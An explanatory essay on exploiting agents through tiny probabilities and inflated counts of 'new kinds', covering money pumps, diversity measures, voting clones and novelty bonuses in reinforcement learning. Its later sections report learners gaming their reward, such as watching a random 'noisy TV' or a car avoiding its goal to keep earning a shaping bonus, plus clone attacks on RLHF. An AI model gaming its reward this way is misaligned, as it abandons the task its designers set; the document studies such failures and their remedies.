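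The agent has to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this as an answer to his own St. Petersburg problem. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, using a similar comparison of death rates. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. The stranger with a 1 in 100,000 chance of delivering a million records would fail to persuade a collector who used Buffon's threshold but would persuade one who used Condorcet's.

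An agent that ignores chances below some threshold can still take long shots just above it. At Monton's threshold, an additive collector without a cap would give up 10 utils for a promise of about 2 × 10^16 kinds. Just below the threshold, the size of the prize stops mattering. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the agent does not prefer creating 10^80 lives, at odds a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, to creating one life at odds just above it.

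In the simplest version, the agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen, and then maximizes expected utility. Which outcomes it ignores depends on how finely it divides them. This is a particular problem for an agent that cares about differences between kinds. Suppose a shop sells a mystery box containing one of 20,000 records that a collector hasn't heard. If each record has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being in the box, a collector with Buffon's threshold would ignore every possible outcome and could not value the box.

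The collector could instead group outcomes that have the same utility, which makes the box worth exactly 0.632. But if it likes some records very slightly more than others, the groups split up again. A better version, tail discounting, orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. Under this rule, with Buffon's threshold, a St. Petersburg ticket for unheard records is worth about 14 records.

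Another version ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore either gives fanatical recommendations of its own or produces circular preferences, which would expose the agent to the dean's original trick.

Ignoring tiny chances can also fail when small risks accumulate. Kosonen describes an asteroid that many separate defence systems could probably stop together, though each has only a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody tries. An adversary could exploit the same weakness in a single collector. Suppose a dealer offers 0.001 utils for accepting a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing the whole collection, worth 632 utils. A collector that ignores the risk and judges each deal separately will accept every time. After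 100,000 offers, it has a 99.3% chance of having lost everything, in return for at most 100 utils.

### Kosonen's money pumps

Kosonen shows that agents who ignore small probabilities can be exploited even when they plan ahead. Suppose an additive collector ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000. A ticket with exactly that chance of winning a million unheard records is worth 63 utils to the collector, who holds a voucher that will turn into the ticket unless a one-in-a-million accident happens. The voucher's chance of winning is therefore slightly below 1 in 10,000, so the collector considers it worthless and will pay a dealer up to 63 utils to exchange it for the ticket.

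An expected-utility maximizer would pay only 0.00006 for this exchange. The dealer leaves the collector almost certain to be worse off, though not completely certain, because the accident might have happened. Capping utility as well reduces the loss. If U can't exceed 100, the ticket is worth at most 0.01, so the dealer can't charge more than that.

The other pump does guarantee a loss. It uses the axiom of Independence, which requires that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, all else equal. An agent that ignores small probabilities violates this axiom because combining gambles can push a probability below the agent's threshold.

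Suppose the collector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the first round of a lottery. If it passes, it wins 1,000 unheard records, but a dealer will offer to exchange them for a 1 in 20 chance of a million. The collector would then accept, since the gamble is worth 50 times as much as the 1,000 records. Before the first round, however, the chance of winning the million records is only 1 in 20,000, so the collector regards the gamble as worthless. Because it foresees that it would accept the exchange, it pays the dealer 0.5 utils not to offer it. It could have kept its original chance for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the exchange.

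The collector could decide in advance to refuse the exchange and keep to that decision. But after passing the first round, it would then have to turn down an offer it considers 50 times better than what it has. Kosonen examines this and other responses, finds none plausible, and concludes that the Independence pump greatly weakens the case for ignoring small probabilities. The same pump works on people who ignore whatever they know won't happen. They may know that a lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, but no longer know it once the first five match.

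Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds a broader problem for agents that always prefer a slight improvement in every outcome to a tiny extra chance of something astronomically better. If there is no best or worst possible outcome, a series of such choices can leave an agent with a prospect it likes less than the one it started with.

### Refusing to pay

The collector could keep its utilities and probabilities as they are and never pay muggers. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* notes that agents known to ignore threats receive fewer of them. Muggers spend time and take risks to get paid, so a mugger who knows the collector won't pay has no reason to approach it.

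This requires the collector to tell threats from trades. A useful test is whether the other party would still carry out its plan if it were sure the collector would refuse. A mugger who would burn records only to extract a payment probably wouldn't burn them in that case. A music service that charges for 10,000 new recordings isn't threatening anyone, and a collector who refused all its offers would miss real opportunities.

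The policy fails against anyone who wants to carry out the threat for its own sake, as the essay's author concedes. It also fails when there is no mugger to discourage. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, which is ten lives in expectation. Similarly, the collector might have a 10^−20 chance of finding 10^22 unheard recordings in a remote cave, and the collector's policy has no effect on whether they are there.

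An uncapped agent may not even be able to justify a policy of refusing muggers. Suppose refusing prevents a thousand muggings in which the agent would lose 10 utils each, or 10,000 in total. If there is also a 10^−20 chance that refusing will make the agent lose 10^30 new kinds, the expected loss is 10^10 utils, so an agent that chooses policies by expected utility would start paying muggers again. To keep refusing, it would have to treat the policy as a fixed rule and never weigh it against the alternatives.

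David Lewis noted that if you see a swindler coming, "you can refuse to do business with him." But he argued that anyone open to a Dutch book values the same transaction in two different ways, and refusing to trade doesn't change that.

The table assumes that utility would be additive and uncapped without the remedy.

| Remedy | What it stops | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded function of the total, with a low cap | Pascal's mugging at tiny odds, McGee's bets, the ticket exchange | Choices depend on what exists elsewhere; the agent refuses large gains near the ceiling |
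| Bounded function of the total, with a very high cap | McGee's bets and the ticket exchange as certain losses | Almost no protection from Pascal's mugging |
| Fixed, shrinking weights with a low total | The same schemes as a low cap | An arbitrary ranking that others can target; the agent almost ignores kinds near the bottom |
| Ignoring chances below a threshold | Pascal's mugging below the threshold; tail discounting also gives St. Petersburg tickets a finite price | Kosonen's money pumps; small risks accumulate; the simplest version depends on how the agent divides outcomes |
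| Never paying muggers | Threats from anyone who expects to profit and knows the policy | No help with threats made for their own sake or with natural long shots; the agent must tell threats from trades |

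## Who decides what counts as a different good, and can the count be inflated?

So far we have taken the list of kinds as given, but an agent that gains from every new kind needs a rule for telling kinds apart. Anyone who can cheaply make things that count as new under that rule can ask the agent for a lot in return.

Melodies show how easily the count can be inflated. There are 12^100, or about 8 × 10^107, sequences of 100 notes drawn from 12 pitches, and that short description covers them all. A computer that writes out a million sequences a second produces 86 billion in a day, so the dealer, unlike Pascal's mugger, can deliver what it promises. If the collector counts each sequence as a separate kind, one day's output is worth about 55 billion utils, and the collector would trade every record it owns for it.

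The collector might be stricter and count two melodies as different kinds only if they differ in more than half their notes. We can pick any melody, cross out the roughly 10^81 melodies that differ from it in 50 notes or fewer, pick another from what is left, and repeat until none remain. This yields at least 6 × 10^26 melodies, all of different kinds, which is more than the 10^21 kinds that the mugger with odds of 10^−20 needed.

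A threshold also doesn't sort things neatly into kinds. In *Diversity*, a survey of how economists measure variety, Nehring and Puppe point out that x can be similar to y, and y to z, without x being similar to z. Then y could be grouped with either x or z. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed counting the smallest number of groups the items can be divided into so that all members of each group are similar to each other, which is two in this case. This gives a definite count, but a collector with diminishing returns still has to know whether y duplicates x or z.

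### Distances and attributes

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, calculated the diversity of a collection from the distances between pairs of items. In the simplest version, a new item increases diversity by its distance from the nearest item already in the collection. An exact copy adds nothing, and a copy of a melody with one note changed adds very little.

The total can depend on the order items arrive in. Suppose record B lies halfway between A and C, at a distance of 1 from each. A collector who starts with A and adds B, then C, gains 1 + 1 = 2. Adding C first and then B gives 2 + 1 = 3.

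A dealer can build a money pump from this if the collector prices every purchase and sale by the rule. The collector owns A and pays 2 for C, then 1 for B. The dealer now offers to buy C back. Its nearest neighbour is B, so the collector accepts 1 for it, and then accepts 1 for B. The collector has only A again and is 1 unit poorer. (A cent added to each offer would make the collector strictly prefer every trade.)

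Weitzman knew that the total can depend on the order. This dependence disappears if, among any three items, the two largest distances are always equal, as in an evolutionary tree. For other cases, Weitzman proposed a formula that in effect uses the order with the highest total, which is 3 here. Each collection then has a single value, so this pump stops working. But Nehring and Puppe object that, under this formula, an item can add more value as the collection grows. For example, C adds 1 to a collection that contains only B, and 2 to one that contains A and B.

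Nehring and Puppe's own proposal, set out in full in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), gives a weight to each attribute an item can have. The diversity of a collection is the total weight of the attributes that at least one item has. Suppose being a mammal has weight 0.5, a whale's other attributes total 1, a rhino's other attributes also total 1, and a shark's attributes total 1.5. A whale and a shark together score 3, but a whale and a rhino score only 2.5, because "mammal" counts once. A second whale adds nothing, and the amount an item adds can never increase as the collection grows.

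The result depends entirely on the list of attributes. Suppose the list for melodies contains only facts such as "the ninth note is F sharp". There are 1,200 of these, and twelve melodies, each repeating a single pitch a hundred times, cover them all. The other 10^108 melodies then add nothing for a collector who has those twelve, which seems too strict. If the exact sequence also counts as an attribute, every new melody adds value again and the dealer can keep selling to the collector.

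Someone therefore has to choose the list of attributes. A set of n items allows 2^n − 1 possible attributes, or about 10^30 for a hundred records. Nehring and Puppe suggest admitting only attributes that fit a pattern, such as ranges of weight, which excludes "weighs an odd number of grams". On a sensible list, Trammell's double-sized loaf has no new attribute and the smartphone has several. A seller would prefer a list that gives the loaf a new attribute too.

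### Counting by similarity

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure in 2012 that takes account of both how common each kind is and how similar the kinds are. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, give the formula as

D = (Σ p_i (Zp)_i^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

Here p_i is the proportion of items that belong to kind i, and Z_ij is the similarity of kinds i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. (Zp)_i is the average similarity between kind i and an item drawn at random from the collection. The number q, called the order, sets how much rare kinds matter, with higher orders giving them less weight. At order 2 the formula becomes

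D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j, summed over all i and j,

which is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two items drawn at random. The result is an effective number of kinds. A collection with D = 33 is as diverse as 33 equally common kinds that have nothing in common.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally common items and every pair has similarity s. The two draws pick the same item once in a thousand times, so

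D = 1,000 / (1 + 999s).

The effective number of kinds is 1,000 when s = 0, about 2 when s = 0.5, and about 1.01 when s = 0.99. Every other order gives the same values, because all the items are equally ordinary.

Machine-learning researchers often use the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022) and which *VendiRL* (2025) applies to the skills a program learns. For n items, it is

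VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by n. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the collection's variation that lies in one independent direction. The score is 1 if all the items are identical and n if they have nothing in common, but in between it can differ enormously from the other measure, as a calculation for equally similar items shows.

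| Similarity of every pair | Leinster–Cobbold, 1,000 items | Leinster–Cobbold, a million items | Vendi Score, 1,000 items | Vendi Score, a million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 | 984 | 921,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

The Leinster–Cobbold measure cannot exceed 1/s, however many items there are. The Vendi Score has no such limit. At s = 0.5 it grows as about 2√n, so a dealer with a million half-similar records has about 2,000 kinds to sell. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) defines versions of other orders, and the version of order 2 has a limit of 1/s², which is 4 here.

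The limit of 1/s also holds when similarities vary, as long as none is below s. If every pair of records has a similarity of at least one in a million, the collector can never count more than a million kinds, the same ceiling that earlier protected it from offers with odds below 1 in 100,000. It has no such protection if some similarities are zero. In one scheme that Leinster and Meckes describe, species have a similarity of 0.8 within a genus, 0.5 within a family and 0 otherwise, so each new family adds a full kind.

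Because the effective number can't exceed 1/s, an attacker who already has many items has little reason to make more. With 1,000 items at s = 0.5, adding another million would raise the effective number by about 0.002, while persuading the agent that s is 0.1 would raise it from about 2 to 9.9.

Even honest people disagree about how similar two things are. The blog post *measuring diversity* (2011) uses the familiar figure that humans share 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees. By that measure, equal numbers of humans and chimpanzees count as 1.01 effective kinds. Under the scheme based on genus and family, they count as 1.33, because the two species belong to different genera in the same family.

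The disagreement is much worse for the melodies. Suppose the collector has all 12^100 of them in equal numbers and uses the Leinster–Cobbold measure of order 2. If similarity is the share of notes that match, two random melodies have an average similarity of 1/12, so there are only 12 effective kinds, while the Vendi Score gives 818. Leinster and Meckes also mention the similarity e^(−d), where d is a distance. If d is the number of notes that differ, the collector has about 4 × 10^37 kinds. If d is the share of notes that differ, the collector has 2.5. The second distance is the first divided by 100, so whoever chooses the unit of distance decides whether the collection is nearly worthless or vast enough for any mugger to use.

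### Gifts that make the agent worse off

Another problem with using effective numbers as an agent's utility is that they depend on proportions, so if half a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. Nehring and Puppe call this a relative conception of diversity, in contrast to an absolute one, on which adding something can never reduce diversity.

A collector with one copy each of ten completely different records has an effective number of ten. If someone sends it 90 more copies of one of them, the effective number at order 2 falls to 1.2. The collector would pay the sender to stop, or would destroy the extra copies. Even a record it has never owned can lower the effective number. Suppose it has equal numbers of A and C, which have a similarity of 0.2, and receives the same number of B, which has a similarity of 0.8 to each. The effective number falls from 1.67 to 1.36.

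The collector can avoid this by scoring its collection by the highest diversity its kinds could have in any proportions. Leinster and Meckes prove that this maximum is the same at every order. A new kind can't lower it, because the proportion of that kind can be set to zero. In the example the maximum stays at 1.67, so adding B does no harm but also adds no value, even though B is far from a copy of anything the collector owns.

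### Clones and false names

Voting theorists have long worried about a similar kind of inflation. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, and called a voting rule independent of clones if adding or removing clones doesn't change the result in any way that matters.

Suppose three voters prefer Ann to Bob and two prefer Bob to Ann. Under the Borda count, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so Ann wins 3 to 2. Now Bob's party also nominates Bill, whom every voter ranks just below Bob. Ann gets 6 points, Bob 7 and Bill 2, so Bob wins although nobody has changed their mind about Ann and Bob. If voters could name only one candidate, Bill would more likely have hurt Bob by splitting his vote.

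According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), Tideman found that only one of the well-known rules he examined, the single transferable vote, was independent of clones. He then devised ranked pairs, which met this requirement in nearly all cases, and in 1989 he and Thomas Zavist modified it to meet the requirement in every case. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) studies both this requirement and a stronger one, and connects them to candidates' decisions about whether to run.

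These results show that a method of choosing can be immune to duplicates, but they apply only partly to the collector. An election has one winner however many candidates stand, so adding a clone can only change who wins, whereas a record that wrongly counts as new increases the collector's total. Voters' rankings also show which candidates are clones, while a single agent has to rely on its own rule for similarity, which the dealer is trying to fool.

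Real duplicates are also rarely exact. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and an algorithm turns the comparisons into a reward function. They prove that adding a near-copy of an answer can significantly change the reward function the standard algorithm learns. Their alternative is robust to near-copies because it gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. In a case study with other language models as judges, cloned answers changed its output much less than they changed the standard algorithm's.

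Online posts can be more or less similar, so *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) weights them using many different similarity cutoffs and averages the resulting weights. With this method, a dealer can't gain much by making records that differ just enough to pass one cutoff.

Both methods could help the collector, but only if it already has a good measure of distance. Procaccia and colleagues assume that people give similar rewards to answers that are close together. That is reasonable when two answers differ only in that one replaces an adjective with a synonym. For the melodies, it would take for granted what needs to be settled, because it is unclear which measure of distance tracks anything worth caring about.

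In auctions, the count that can be inflated is the number of bidders. A false-name bid is a bid submitted under an extra identity. Suppose a seller offers two records in an auction where each winner pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. A rival bids 10 for the pair. The pair is worth only 8 to Carol, so she would lose if she bid honestly. Instead she bids 10 for the first record under one name and 10 for the second under another, and both names win because their bids total 20. If the first name were absent, the other bidders' winning bids would total 10. With it present, they still total 10, all from her second name. The first name therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does the second.

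This auction rewards honest bidding when every name belongs to a separate person, so the trick shows that a sound rule can fail just because the seller miscounts the bidders. But the seller could check Carol's passport to find out whether both names are hers. The collector can likewise check whether two labels cover the same recording, but no document will show whether two melodies that differ in 50 notes are different enough to be worth having.

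### Is a second copy of a good life worth anything?

The same question arises about lives and experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

One of his reasons is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state already exists somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain. His other main reason concerns evidence. The cosmic background radiation measures 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1, but far more will get it right, which is why a measurement is good evidence. Under Unification each exact experience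 occurs only once, so correct experiences would no longer outnumber mistaken ones.

These arguments seem strong, but they concern the number of experiences, and a second experience could be worth less than the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we live in a simulation with 100 identical copies that never diverge. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of copies is one either way. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, and infers that extra copies of us add little value.

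A collector's utility function also ranks the certain copy higher, giving it 0.632 and the gamble 0.01. Someone could prefer certainty just because they dislike risk, but one commenter notes that this preference itself needs an explanation, such as the first copy being worth more than the hundredth. Another commenter finds indifference more reasonable if someone else is safely running 50 more copies. In that case, the collector's function also gives almost nothing to either option.

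An agent that values every copy fully is easy to exploit in a different way. Bostrom describes a computer that runs a conscious mind, and imagines splitting each of its wires lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Once the two halves can no longer affect each other, there are two computers and, under Duplication, two experiences. An agent that adds up happy experiences would count this as doubling their value, although only insulation has been added. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* argues that functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind, implies too many minds when someone duplicates one.

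Unification has the opposite weakness, because an exact copy of an experience adds nothing but any difference makes it count as new. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill considers a copy in which a background object is a slightly different shade. If we add up the welfare of all distinct experiences, this copy adds essentially as much value as the original. An ordinary computer screen can show 16.8 million colours, so changing the colour of a vase in the background could turn one happy experience into 16.8 million. MacAskill tried to base his view on Unification but was put off by the ideal future it implied, a huge number of almost identical lives.

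On his own view, the exact copy and the repainted one each add almost as much value as the original, because near-copies lose much of their value only once there are a great many. In Forethought's draft, the more two experiences differ, the less they reduce each other's value, and there is no minimum difference that makes an experience new.

Those distances are value judgements. MacAskill wants them to capture only "variety worth having", which presumably excludes vases, and leaves open whether any independent notion of similarity could support them. This makes it hard to exploit the view with trivial differences, but it leaves someone who disputes a distance with nothing to appeal to except other judgements about which worlds are better.

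It also matters whether the view compares whole lives or experiences. If it compares whole lives, it favours helping people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even when those with common lives are worse off and would gain more. MacAskill therefore leans towards comparing experiences. He also doesn't count a difference in welfare as making two experiences different in type, since otherwise making one person richer could count as creating a new kind of life.

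For bad experiences, he is willing to consider a different rule, that all suffering is a single type. Otherwise, a world of varied tortures would be worse than one with the same amount of a single torture, and a torturer could improve the world by making every victim suffer in the same way.

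## What do learners rewarded for new states do when novelty never runs out?

Engineers who reward a program for novelty must define what counts as new, and can then observe the behaviour that definition produces. These programs learn by reinforcement, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and gradually favour the actions that earn more. This works badly when rewards are rare. A learner that scores only by reaching the exit of a large maze may wander for millions of steps without scoring, and so learn nothing about where the exit is. A novelty bonus also rewards it for reaching new places, so it keeps exploring before it finds the exit.

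### Four ways to pay for novelty

The count bonus described earlier is β/√n for the n-th visit to a state. Over 10,000 steps, a learner that stays in one state collects about 199β. One that divides its time equally among 100 states collects about 1,859β, and one that finds a new state at every step collects 10,000β.

Counting works only if the learner meets the same state more than once. Two camera images of a room almost never match pixel for pixel, so a learner that counted exact images would treat every glance as new. Pseudo-counts get around this with a program that estimates how probable each image is. Suppose it gives an image a probability of ρ, and raises this to ρ′ after the learner sees the image. If the estimates came from ordinary counting, and went from N sightings in n steps to N + 1 in n + 1, then

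N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The learner uses this N, the pseudo-count, as its count. An image whose probability rises from 1% to 2% counts as seen about once before, and one whose probability rises only to 1.1% counts as seen about ten times. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works through a predictor that tallies four possible observations and starts each tally at one, which makes the pseudo-count equal the true count plus one. With images, the pseudo-count depends on which ones the predictor treats as alike, so choosing a predictor raises the same difficulty as choosing a similarity measure.

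Another approach is to reward surprise. The learner trains a model to predict what it will see after each action, and its bonus is the squared error of that prediction. Since the model improves with practice, familiar places should stop giving a bonus.

In random network distillation (RND), the learner predicts something about the current image instead of the next one. One neural network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each image the learner sees, and the bonus is the squared error. This error is larger for images unlike those the second network has trained on, so it roughly measures how rarely the learner has seen anything similar.

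Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divides most bonuses into those for novel states and those for prediction errors. Both kinds fade with experience, which Yuan considers a drawback. A learner may stop exploring before it finds the task reward, but a bonus that never fades can be worse.

### A television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners whose only reward was their own prediction error in 54 environments. They compressed each image into a list of features before measuring the error, because small irrelevant details can dominate the error in raw pixels. In one version, the features came from a network that learnt to infer which action the learner took between two images, so they mostly described things the learner could affect. With these features, learners outscored random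 play in 75% of the 48 Atari games, although they never saw the score. They also avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

However, prediction error has a weakness as a bonus, because it persists when outcomes are random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the learner watches. Over 10,000 steps, the learner receives 2,500 units of reward from the screen. A corridor gives no reward once the model has learnt it. A learner with this bonus values unpredictability more than variety, so a screen that shows only two numbers can keep it watching.

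Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this happen in the games, so they built a maze to test for it. The maze had nine rooms, and the learner started in the one furthest from the goal. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Learners with no bonus never found the goal, while learners with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the learner an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some learners did learn to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

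The television is part of the maze, and nobody profits when the learner watches it. The experiment shows that a source of endless surprise can keep such a learner watching, but not how easily someone could find or build one for a learner they didn't design. If watching earns more total reward than searching, the learner isn't making a mistake by that standard. The designer loses, because they added the bonus as a training aid and wanted the learner to reach the goal. Of the kinds of exploitation in the first section, this is closest to selling cheap imitations to a collector who counts every new label as a new record.

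Features that describe only what the learner can affect also fail when there is a remote control. They can filter out leaves blowing in the wind, but not the channel, because the learner can change it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, dealt with this sort of noise by having the model predict both what the learner would see next and how far off that prediction was likely to be because of randomness. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted randomness. For the screen that shows 0 or 1, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Predicting huge randomness everywhere would otherwise lower the model's training loss, so the loss includes a penalty for large estimates.

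The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the identical image, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new bonus ended up about equal for both kinds of pair. In grid worlds with four and six rooms, the two bonuses produced similar exploration without a television. With one, only learners with the new bonus explored much of the world.

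### A few channels or an endless supply

A learner that keeps an actual count of its visits to each state eventually stops watching a television with few channels. Suppose the television has K channels, the learner could earn a steady task reward of r per step elsewhere, and it watches as long as the next channel's novelty bonus exceeds r. After the learner has seen every channel n times, each channel's bonus is about β/√n, so the learner leaves after roughly K(β/r)² steps. If r is a tenth of β, it watches a ten-channel television for 1,000 steps and a million-channel one for 100 million.

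The supply of channels is effectively endless if the screen can show enough different pictures. An 8-by-8 grid of black and white dots has 1.8 × 10^19 patterns, and a learner that saw a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to see them all. Until then, each new pattern earns the full bonus β. Making β smaller than the task reward r wouldn't help a learner that has yet to find that reward, since any bonus is better than none.

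In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) draw the same distinction for RND. A screen that flips at random among a few preset images doesn't distract it for long, because RND never has to predict which image comes next, and the second network soon learns them all. But a screen that shows an endless series of new images could hold the learner forever, even if they appeared in a fixed order, because RND rewards novelty rather than randomness.

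*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this. The learner searched a randomly laid out maze for a red box while carrying a television it could switch on at any time. Each time it did, it saw a new image of white noise, so the supply of channels was in effect infinite. Learners with no bonus averaged a score of about 0.85, and learners with any of the established bonuses tested, including RND, scored lower.

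Le and colleagues' own bonus rewards surprises that differ from earlier surprises. A memory network reconstructs the vector of RND's errors, and the learner is rewarded for the reconstruction error. The network learns to copy patternless noise to its output, so a new screen of white noise earns little reward even though the learner has never seen that exact image. The bonus raised RND's score by about 25%, to 0.9. The improvement over using no bonus is small and comes from averages over five runs in one environment.

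Le and colleagues' method erases part of its memory after every episode, or attempt at the maze. Other designers compute the whole bonus from the current episode, so that the learner is rewarded again for crossing familiar rooms on the way to unfamiliar ones. This can keep a limited set of channels new indefinitely. Suppose training consists of 100 episodes of 100 steps each, and the television has 100 channels. With a permanent count, a learner that watches throughout earns a total bonus of about 1,859β. If the count restarts each episode, every channel is new again, and the learner earns 10,000β, the same as with an endless supply of channels. Here the designer erases the record, as the dealer erased the collector's log to make money.

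### A bonus that cannot pay for going in circles

Lidayan and colleagues offer a more general remedy, which builds on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer chooses a potential, φ, which scores how good a situation is, and pays the learner only for changes in it:

bonus = γφ(after) − φ(before),

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. If γ = 1, the bonuses along any route add up to the final potential minus the initial one. A learner that goes round in a circle and returns to the same potential has earned nothing, however many laps it makes.

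In the 1999 version, φ depends only on the learner's current state. Lidayan and colleagues let it depend on the whole history of training, so it can also measure what the learner has discovered. They prove that if φ is bounded and never falls, then for any margin ε there is a point in training after which every policy that is best with the bonus comes within ε of the best possible task reward.

Within an episode the intermediate potentials cancel, so one policy can gain an artificial advantage over another only through the potential at the end. Because the potential φ is bounded and never falls, it must eventually settle. Once it has less than ε left to rise, no policy can gain more than ε from it. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the designer has to add the rest of its bonus at the last step. The proof also doesn't establish how long φ takes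 to settle.

An endless television breaks the condition if φ is the number of different pictures seen. Watching it for a 100-step episode always adds 100 to the potential, so with γ = 1 the learner gets a bonus 100 larger than under any policy that finds nothing new, even in the thousandth episode. The designer could cap the potential, for example by using 100(1 − e^(−n/100)) for n pictures. After 1,000 pictures, another 100 would add only 0.003, but the learner would also get almost no bonus for entering a room it had never seen.

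This is the same bounded function that, in the discussion of caps, made an agent near the cap indifferent to large gains. It does less harm here because designers want the bonus to fade eventually and the task reward has no cap, so the only danger is that the bonus fades too soon.

Lidayan and colleagues use a two-part measure of curiosity to avoid rewarding the learner for watching random pictures. The first part is a potential based on how unfamiliar the current state is to a model that stays fixed within the episode. The second is the best accuracy the learner's predictions have reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which random pictures can't keep improving.

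They tested this in a world of eight states in a row, with the task reward at the far end. In the second and third states, an action called "watch TV" moved the learner at random to one of those two states. When the original curiosity bonus was strong enough, learners reliably settled there and earned almost no task reward. With the converted bonus, they reached the far end sooner than learners with no bonus. Because the TV led to only two states, the experiment did not test endless novelty, and the evidence for that case is the theorem.

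Another test shows why the potential should never fall. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on one of the slopes. When the researchers rewarded it directly for its distance from the bottom, it learnt to avoid the flag so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn, perhaps because it lost the bonus every time it rolled back. When they used the greatest distance reached so far instead, the car learnt to reach the flag sooner than with no bonus.

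### Rewarding improvement

Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, also pays for better predictions, but it measures the improvement wherever the learner happens to be. It works as follows:

1. A model predicts the next observation, and the learner records the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. A second network learns from these records to estimate how large an error the previous version of the model would have made in the same situation.
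3. The bonus is that estimate minus the current error, both as logarithms.
4. After a fixed number of steps, both networks update and the cycle repeats.

On a screen of pure noise, the old model and the new one predict equally badly, so the bonus averages zero. In a corridor that the model is learning to predict, the error falls and the learner receives the bonus until there is nothing left to learn. The paper proves that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained about the model's parameters, and that it is zero when nothing has been learnt. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, an assumption that random photographs on a screen do not satisfy.

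On the handwritten digits, LPM's bonus fell to zero for both the fixed and the random pairs after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the random pairs for part of that time. A third bonus, EDT, rewards the distance between a new state and the nearest one in the episode's memory, much like Weitzman's rule for adding an item to a collection. It remained higher for the random pairs.

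The maze test used three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. LPM learners visited an average of 1,434 when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when they had an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. These were the best results for each kind of noise, but EDT did slightly better than LPM without noise.

A version of the car problem shows more clearly what a learner loses by being robust. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the learner reached. In the noisy condition, the learner could take an action that froze the car and returned random observations.

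| What the bonus rewards | Cells reached without noise (%) | Cells reached with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from states in the episode's memory (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Rescaled distance between states (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND error | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus expected randomness | 33.0 | 13.2 |
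| Prediction error on features the learner can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the six other methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over rewarding disagreement among models is also uncertain, since each figure comes from five runs and LPM's results with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

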